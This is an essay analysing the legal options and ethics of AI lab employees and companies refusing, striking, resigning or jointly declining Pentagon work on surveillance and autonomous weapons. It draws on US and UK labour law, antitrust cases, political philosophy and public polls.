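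A joint letter is plainly concerted, but its purpose can leave it unprotected. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Court held that workers may campaign on wider issues, such as the minimum wage, but that the link to their interests as employees can become too thin. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found it too thin in a 2004 case involving Orchard Park, a nursing home. Employees had called a state hotline about excessive heat, and the board held that the Act did not protect them because they had called for the residents' sake and not their own. The February 2026 letter asking Google not to help with surveillance of Americans looks a lot like that call. A letter asking that no engineer have to build weapons would stand on firmer ground because it concerns the signers' own duties.

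Three of the people Google fired in 2019 had campaigned against its work for the US border agency. A regional office of the board at first rejected their claims, but the board's acting general counsel reversed that decision in 2021. The same year, Amazon settled with two designers it had fired after they criticised its climate record and warehouse safety. Their case was probably easier because warehouse safety is a working condition.

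The Act does not cover supervisors, or managers who help make company policy. Under a 2006 board decision, an engineer who uses her own judgement to assign significant work to others, and is accountable for the result, can count as a supervisor even if she spends only 10 to 15 percent of her time doing this. The directors and vice presidents who signed Google's April letter almost certainly had no protection under the Act, although their names were the most likely to worry management.

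Someone who wins such a case gets her job back and her lost pay, minus whatever she earned elsewhere. An engineer on $600,000 a year who finds a job with the same pay after two months would recover about $100,000, which is unlikely to deter a company the size of Google.

Since 1937, California's Labor Code has forbidden employers to use the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity, and in 1979 the state's highest court ruled that this includes campaigning for a cause. The code fits the February letter better than the federal Act does, because the cause need not concern working conditions. It is less clear whether the code protects employees who attack their employer's own contracts.

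### Contracts that silence people, and laws that let them speak

An employee may also have signed away her right to criticise. DeepMind's researchers did so for life, under a clause that Sofia Liguori made public. Steinhorn reports that Liguori looked for an equally restrictive clause at the other leading labs and found none.

OpenAI had a similar clause until 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and its documents let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, did not sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman apologised and the company released former employees from them.

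British law limits what DeepMind can enforce. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker making a "protected disclosure", which includes information about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even abroad. A disclosure is not protected if the worker commits an offence by making it, for example by revealing official secrets. Opinions are not protected either, so the DeepMind clause still applies to most of what people write in open letters.

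American whistleblower laws have gaps. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or inside the company. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the Pentagon says it is buying AI for lawful activity. An older federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about illegality, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public. It doesn't protect employees who talk to the press, and it largely excludes work for the intelligence agencies, where the worries about surveillance are greatest. Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when the February letters circulated.

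These laws protect people who report something. Few of them help someone who simply won't do the work.

### Refusing a task

Suppose thirteen of the twenty engineers decline the surveillance project and keep doing the rest of their jobs. Under American labour law this is a partial strike, which isn't protected, on the reasoning that employees can't draw their pay while choosing which orders to follow. In 1946 a federal appeals court let the retailer Montgomery Ward fire clerks who had refused to process orders from a plant where other workers were on strike. The thirteen would be safer if they stopped work altogether over a grievance about their own duties.

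British employers can respond almost as harshly. In the 1980s, housing officers in the London borough of Tower Hamlets did all their work except answering councillors' enquiries, which was a small part of the job. The council had warned them that it would not accept partial work, and in 1989 the Court of Appeal ruled that it could withhold all of their pay.

Some exceptions protect people who refuse to break the law and people with certain beliefs. California forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. The phrase "any lawful use" makes this protection hard to rely on, because an engineer would have to prove that a particular use was unlawful, and she may lack the clearance to know what the use is.

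Federal law also requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless that would place a substantial burden on the business, and regulators extend this to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court awarded unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who quit when his foundry moved him to making tank turrets. He had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, and a colleague of the same faith saw nothing wrong with the turret work, but the Court accepted his distinction. British equality law also protects some secular philosophical beliefs. Each objector must still prove their own sincerity, which will be harder for an engineer who objects to one contract and not to war in general.

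### Striking

An American company may not fire employees for a lawful strike, but since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) it has been able to hire permanent replacements. The strikers then get their jobs back only as vacancies arise, which is less of a threat to employees who are hard to replace. In 1939, after a sit-down strike at a metals company, the Supreme Court held that employees who occupy the premises lose all protection. That ruling weakened the legal position of the staff Google fired over sit-ins in 2024. In August 2025 Microsoft fired four employees over protests against its work for the Israeli military. Two of them had taken part in a sit-in at its president's office. A month later the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after the *Guardian* had reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

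Two Supreme Court cases from 1982 deal with strikes over foreign policy. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo. Dockworkers in Boston refused to unload Russian wood for the importer Allied International, which sued. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* the justices unanimously held that this was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning that the union had put pressure on businesses with which it had no dispute. The union argued that it was making a political protest and wanted nothing from the employers. The Court answered that the law made no exception for political motives and that the First Amendment did not protect conduct meant to coerce.

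In Jacksonville, Florida, members of the same union refused to load a chemical bound for the Soviet Union. The union had promised in its contract not to strike, so their employer asked a court to order them back to work. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association*, six justices held that a 1932 law barred federal courts from issuing such an order, even though the strike was political. An employer in that position can seek damages or discipline the strikers, but it can't get a court order ending the strike while an arbitrator decides whether the strike broke the contract.

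A strike by lab employees against a Pentagon contract would differ from the Boston case because the dockworkers had no complaint against their employers, whereas Google's engineers object to what their own employer signed and asks them to build. That makes a secondary boycott harder to prove. But a union whose declared aim was to make Google drop a customer would come close to the wording of the ban, and no court has decided such a case for an AI company. The ban applies only to labour organisations, which the law defines broadly enough to include an informal committee that deals with management over working conditions.

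The president can also ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it affects a substantial part of an industry and endangers national health or safety. If the Pentagon needs a model within weeks, the lab could deliver it before the strike could resume.

British law protects a strike only if it concerns a trade dispute, meaning one that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as pay, duties or conditions. The union must also ballot its members and give notice. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. But in a later ruling by Britain's highest court, one of the judges warned that a union can't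 turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write it into the contract.

This approach still worked for schoolteachers in 1993. They refused to administer new national tests, which many of them opposed on educational grounds, but they had balloted on the extra workload. The Court of Appeal accepted that the dispute was mainly about workload. AI researchers who want a lawful strike would do better to ask for control over their own duties than to ask their employer to end a contract.

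### The DeepMind union drive

The DeepMind campaign in London makes both kinds of demand. Nolan reports that its supporters want Google to restore its old commitment against weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Only the third demand clearly concerns the supporters' own job duties. The wider campaign also plans "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Without a ballot, these strikes would have no legal protection.

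In early May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted on whether to ask the company to recognise the union, and 98 percent of those who voted were in favour. Nolan notes that this was not a vote of the whole staff. The company declined on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, before the union and its partner, Unite, could seek recognition without Google's consent. The unions reportedly applied in November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order recognition.

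Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and would cover 1,200 people. Nolan had put the number at around 1,000 in May, and the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) said over 1,000. The committee does not appear to have published confirmation of a ballot or a number yet. Its *CAC Outcome* (2025) page on the same two unions concerns an application about Google UK, made months before the DeepMind campaign's vote.

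Before any ballot, the committee decides whether to accept the application, and it accepts most (*CAC Annual Report 2024-25*). It then invites both sides to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of staff for whom the union would negotiate. If they can't agree, the committee decides. It did so 13 times in 2025-26 and chose the union's proposal in nine of those cases (*CAC Annual Report 2025-26*). Until the unit is settled, nobody knows exactly how many people could vote. The committee can also be slow. The Communication Workers Union applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee took until June 2026 to declare that the union was not entitled to do so (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

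If a ballot takes place, the union needs more yes votes than no votes. Until 2026, Britain also required yes votes from 40 percent of the whole unit, or 480 people in a unit of 1,200.

Google is right that recognising a union would legally oblige it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not military contracts. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of the drive to represent Google's wider British workforce, asks for bargaining on only those subjects. But an employer may agree to bargain over more, and the law on trade disputes covers more subjects than the law on compulsory bargaining. A recognised union could therefore ballot for a strike over a right to refuse projects even if Google declined to negotiate over it. Google would probably ask a court to rule that the dispute was really about the Pentagon.

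The unions' access to staff has since improved. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. The agreement followed a new law that gave unions a right to enter workplaces. In the United States, by contrast, 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn.

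### Resigning together

Courts in both countries will not order an employee to keep working, so a group resignation is the hardest refusal for an employer or a government to stop. The American law that allows the 80-day suspension of strikes does not require any individual to work without consent. Employees should still give the notice that their contracts require. A senior manager who recruits colleagues for a competitor before leaving may breach a duty to her employer. This could have been a problem for OpenAI's executives in 2023 if the staff had moved to Microsoft.

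Employees' losses from resigning come mostly from their contracts. Labs pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An engineer with $2 million of shares vesting evenly over four years forfeits $1.5 million if she leaves after one. Suppose resigning forfeits shares worth 1, in addition to the two-lab payoffs, whether or not the refusal succeeds. Her gain from success then falls from 3 to 2 and her loss from failure rises from 4 to 5, so her threshold probability rises from 4/7 to 5/7, or 71 percent. Another employer can reduce this loss by replacing the shares, as Microsoft's 2023 offer in effect promised to do.

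A contract may also restrict where an employee works next. California refuses to enforce nearly all clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. English courts enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some British staff out of rival labs for up to a year on full pay. An engineer in London therefore has worse alternatives if she quits than a colleague in the same job in California.

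### Rival firms agreeing not to supply

Companies face the strictest rules. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification. Four Supreme Court cases show how the law treats groups that refuse for a cause.

| Case | Who refused together | Their stated aim | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
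| *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) | Engineers who would not discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them | Safe buildings | Illegal |
| *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) | Black residents of a Mississippi county who stopped buying from white merchants | Racial equality | The First Amendment protects the peaceful boycott |
| *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) | Dentists who would not send X-rays to insurers | Good treatment | Illegal |
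| *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) | About 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. | Higher fees, and so a better defence for their clients | Illegal |

The Washington lawyers are the closest match to AI labs, because their customer was a government. They stopped taking new cases in September 1983, and within about two weeks the city had raised their hourly pay from $30 in court and $20 outside it to $35 for both. They argued that their boycott was political, like the one in Mississippi. The Court replied that the Mississippi residents had sought rights that the Constitution already promised them, while the lawyers had sought more money for themselves.

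If labs jointly refused to allow mass surveillance, it would help their legal case that they were not asking for more money. But they would still be competitors agreeing on the terms they would accept, so that no customer could get better terms by turning to another lab. Such an agreement restricts competition even if everyone's motives are good. National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) is a bad precedent for the labs because the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself endangers the public. A judge might weigh the agreement's benefits instead of condemning it outright, but the labs would probably still lose. The Justice Department, which is part of the government they would be refusing, could prosecute them. The government could also sue as an injured customer for three times its losses.

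Labs have two safer legal options. Each can decide on its own not to sell, and they can lobby together, because the Supreme Court has exempted joint petitions to government from the Sherman Act since 1961. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could jointly ask Congress to ban autonomous weapons, but they could not agree to withhold their models until Congress did so. The Washington lawyers tried roughly that kind of boycott.

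Their employees have more freedom to act together. Congress exempted workers' joint action in labour disputes from competition law, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with employers. Engineers at Google and OpenAI could strike together over their working conditions without breaking the Sherman Act, but they would risk losing the exemption if they planned the strike with their chief executives.

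A lab that refuses alone may still face the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act lets the president require "any person", defined to include individuals as well as companies, to accept and perform defence contracts. It excludes contracts of employment, however, so an order could apply to a self-employed consultant but could not conscript a company's engineers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without its two limits, though no court has tested that argument.

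The Act also contains an exemption from competition law for agreements among rival companies. It covers only agreements that the government itself has sponsored.

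## Should lab employees be able to block a government's choice?

American law lets engineers resign together and lets each lab turn down a contract, but that doesn't settle whether they should use that freedom to stop something an elected government wants. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in February 2026 that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, so no company may dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". "That is not democratic," he added, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Both men were talking about a company, but their complaint applies at least as well to employees, because voters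 didn't elect them and can't remove them.

### Declining to sell and vetoing a policy

The usual reply is that a supplier who refuses to sell isn't vetoing the government's decision. Amodei accepts Michael's premise, and Anthropic says that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The United States has had no draft since 1973, and a president who can't find enough recruits for a war has to change the plan, but nobody accuses the people who didn't enlist of seizing a veto. Anthropic also says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a refusal Michael would probably not call undemocratic.

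His appeal to Congress is also incomplete. Congress never required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms, and Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, the law Congress did pass to compel supply.

But this reply gets weaker as more suppliers refuse. If every lab declines, each has still only turned down a contract, but the government can't get the system at all. Employees who stop their own company from selling have also overridden an employer that was willing to sell. So the more effective a coalition is, the more it resembles what Michael and Hegseth describe.

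Altman agreed with much of their argument. In early March he told an investor conference that the democratic process has deep flaws but is "better than all other systems", and that people shouldn't abandon it because they dislike whoever is in charge, according to AlterNet's *'Opportunistic and sloppy'*. Yet in the same week he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) also quotes him calling the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". His promise about surveillance implies that he too thinks a company may sometimes refuse what an elected government has made lawful, because even if the Constitution outranks any statute, OpenAI would be deciding for itself what the Constitution means.

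### Lawful but wrong

Michael told reporters that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance". CBS News reported that he also offered to acknowledge those laws in writing, but Anthropic suggested this was inadequate. An acknowledgement would not have covered the bulk data that agencies may legally buy.

The department also mostly decides for itself what is lawful in secret operations, so an engineer who agrees to any lawful use accepts its judgement in advance. Alex Turner's example in *Why I left Google DeepMind* is the campaign of strikes on boats off Venezuela, which had killed 215 people by late June 2026. Independent lawyers saw possible war crimes, including second strikes on shipwrecked survivors, while the Pentagon insisted that its actions were legal.

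Michael could fairly respond that legislators should fill gaps in the law. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) takes this view without siding with him. It argues that the public should ban these uses if it finds them unacceptable, and strengthen the legal protections around procurement if it dislikes how the government pressed Anthropic. Legislation is the right remedy, but that doesn't tell an engineer what to do this month, when Congress has passed no such law and her manager wants the work done.

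### What engineers don't know

Officials also know things that engineers don't. The Republic reported that Michael described a commander with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. An engineer who has never seen a threat briefing may not realise that her principle rules out such defences. Officials told Axios they feared that Anthropic would raise questions at critical moments, which the company denies.

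This is a strong argument against letting engineers judge particular operations. It is weaker against general rules, because nobody needs classified information to think that software shouldn't choose which people to kill. Neither of Michael's examples requires killing anyone, and the February letter objected only to killing without human oversight. Engineers also know things that officials don't, such as how often a model misidentifies people or objects.

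### Rivals whose engineers can't refuse

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, defended military work by citing the danger from abroad. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said that nobody can take for granted that democratic values will win. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that powerful models, including Chinese ones, are now widely available, so Google would not keep them out of anyone's hands by abstaining. At a staff meeting in January 2026, he called it "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times.

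His argument can be taken further. Engineers in an authoritarian state can't safely organise a refusal, so a worldwide norm of refusing would in practice disarm only democracies.

Turner answers that even if the whole premise is true, including that America needs autonomous weapons to survive, a lab doesn't have to accept every use. Google could have supplied what helps against China and declined the rest. This argument is stronger for surveillance of Americans, which would do little to deter China, than for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs human approval for each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Refusing to supply autonomous weapons therefore requires a further argument, for example that they are too unreliable or make accidental wars more likely.

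### The same tool in other hands

In May 1974, unionist workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against an executive, formed after an election, in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Power-station workers cut the electricity supply, paramilitaries blocked roads, and the executive collapsed within two weeks. The strikers had the scarce skills and unity that organisers at AI labs hope for, and they used them to destroy a compromise that elected politicians had made. Lab engineers could likewise block a missile-warning system, or a government programme that their political side dislikes.

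Turner's account gives this worry some support. His campaign began after federal agents killed two people in January 2026, as an attempt to stop Google from serving immigration agencies, and only later turned to the Pentagon. Immigration enforcement divides Americans by party far more than human control of weapons does. But Turner also wrote to Google's executives that he had no problem with the company working for lawful administrations of either party.

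The 1974 strike shows that being able to stop something doesn't make it right to stop it. Likewise, a government's power to do something doesn't make it right. People who obey can also make abuses possible, and the Norwegian teachers are the obvious example of people who were right to refuse. They were resisting an occupier, however, and people who can vote, sue and publish have other remedies to try before they stop work.

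### Refusing for oneself and refusing to change the outcome

Philosophers have long distinguished refusing to take part from trying to stop others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public breach of the law that appeals to the majority's sense of justice to change a law or policy. A conscientious refuser does not comply, but may have no hope of changing anyone's mind. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Joseph Raz likewise treated conscientious objection as a private act that protects the objector from having to do wrong.

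One way to tell conscientious refusal from an attempt to block a government's choice is to ask whether the refuser would accept a replacement. A pacifist who won't carry a rifle is satisfied if the army sends someone else, but a person trying to stop the war is not. Amodei offered to help the department move to another vendor, so by this test Anthropic's refusal was largely conscientious. The February signers wanted rival labs to refuse as well, so that the Pentagon would have no other lab to turn to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that unions and worker groups likewise urged Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to join Anthropic.

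Acting together does not by itself show that people want to change the outcome.

| | To keep out of the work | To stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | An engineer asks for a transfer | A chief scientist threatens to quit unless the company drops the contract |
| Together | A team asks for transfers at once so that nobody is singled out | Staff at every lab decline so that the government has no supplier |

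An engineer who will refuse only if her team does may set that condition because she cannot afford to lose her job. Her reasons for refusing can still be as personal as a pacifist's.

Medicine has a working rule for private refusals, which the bioethicist Dan Brock defended in 2008. A doctor may decline to provide a legal treatment if she tells the patient about it and refers him to someone willing, and if this doesn't burden him unreasonably. The rule fails when too few willing doctors remain. Roughly two-thirds of Italy's gynaecologists register as conscientious objectors to abortion, which makes a legal service hard to get in some regions. Private refusals can therefore block a policy that a parliament enacted, even if nobody organised them. The rule also looks odd when the objection is grave, because someone who thinks mass surveillance is a serious wrong has little reason to help the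 government find another supplier.

Some philosophers rate public refusal above private refusal. Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people with a sincere moral conviction should be willing to defend it to others. On her view, an engineer who quietly transfers and lets a colleague build the system has a weaker claim to be acting on conscience than one who objects openly.

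Raz, by contrast, argued that citizens of a liberal state have no general right to civil disobedience because they already have fair means of taking part in politics, though a particular act may still be justified. Engineers can vote and lobby too. But much of what the labs have agreed with the Pentagon remains secret, and citizens can't debate contract terms they aren't allowed to read. Engineers who disclose what they lawfully can, and then refuse, may be helping the public take part.

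Strikes raise a different difficulty because strikers stop working but still claim their jobs and want to keep others from doing them. Alex Gourevitch's *Quitting Work but Not the Job* (2016) defends this as resistance to the power employers hold over people who need wages. That argument supports engineers who want the right to turn down a project, because they are resisting their employer's power over them. It gives less support to a strike meant to cancel the contract for everyone, since that strike would mostly protect outsiders and change government policy. Courts draw a similar line when they ask whether a strike concerns working conditions.

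Resignation raises the fewest objections. Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI over its deal, said that surveillance without judges and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", Nolan reported. Her departure left the company free to replace her. But if a hundred people say they will resign unless the company cancels the deal, they are trying to change the outcome and owe the public the same justification as strikers.

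### What the public thinks

Within three weeks of Hegseth's ultimatum, several organisations polled Americans about companies that refuse government demands. ITIF, a technology think tank, sponsored *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), and ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, sponsored *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The polling firm Change Research published *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

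| Poll | Question | Favoured the company's limits | Favoured the government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 1,976 adults | May companies restrict military use, or must they give full access? | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| ARI, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 41% (negotiate limits) | 28% (12% compel it, 16% ban it from business) | 31% unsure |
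| Change Research, 1,541 voters | Who decides if a company objects to a military use? | 42% | 17% | 23% compromise, the rest something else or unsure |

People split by party over the dispute itself, but not over the limits. In Change Research's poll, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth. In ITIF's poll, 81 percent of each party said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against surveillance, released a poll in March in which 66 percent of voters opposed letting the government force companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data, and 53 percent opposed forcing such access for military operations.

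Despite these answers, only 15 percent of respondents to an Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People probably supported Anthropic because they liked its two limits, and answers differ when a question leaves those limits out. In YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026), conducted in April, 62 percent agreed and 14 percent disagreed that industry should build software for Marines who ask for it, just as it should build rifles. Most respondents to ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so their views could easily change. The pollsters also asked about companies rather than employees, and someone could think that Google may refuse the Pentagon but that its engineers may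 not overrule Google.

### Limits that would answer the objections

A coalition could meet several of these objections by limiting what it asks for. The February letter opposed two uses that most Americans also reject. The April letter to Pichai asked Google to refuse all classified work, which would have ruled out missile warning and logistics along with the targeting its signers feared. Michael's complaint that a company can't sell to his department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things" is a serious objection to a demand that broad.

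Refusers can also settle their terms before a contract begins and promise not to interrupt an operation under way. This would address the officials' fear about critical moments. It would also address part of the fear that the D.C. Circuit found reasonable in September, that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

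Openness matters because the public can't argue with a demand it never hears. Turner's plan for Jeff Dean was hard to defend because it depended on Dean privately telling Pichai that he would leave. That may have been the most effective threat available, but it was also the least accountable. Turner's written proposal was easier to defend. It would have let a neutral auditor check compliance, and it would have required the legal memoranda behind the intended uses wherever the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use." A review board from outside the company might reassure more people than a committee of Google staff. In ITIF's poll, an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted body on AI decisions, though only 22 percent chose it, compared with 14 percent each for the military and AI companies.

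Turner's proposal also allowed Google's chief scientist and a large majority of the review body to retire the limits if Congress passed substantial legislation on these uses. Retiring them was optional, so the company would have the last word. A coalition that wants to answer Michael should let its joint refusal lapse automatically once Congress has expressly decided the question, even if Congress allows the use. Members who still object could then resign, but they could no longer claim to be filling a gap until legislators acted. Because Congress may never act, the refusal should also expire after a year or two unless the members vote to renew it.

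A rule against employees blocking a government's choice would need an exception for a law that attacks democracy, such as one authorising surveillance of the opposition, because voters might be unable to reverse it. Any faction can claim that exception, so outsiders would have to be able to check the claim.

None of these limits resolves Hassabis's worry about rivals. That worry barely applies to a refusal confined to surveillance of Americans, but it does apply to a refusal to build autonomous weapons. Signers of the latter should say beforehand what they would do if another country used such weapons first.
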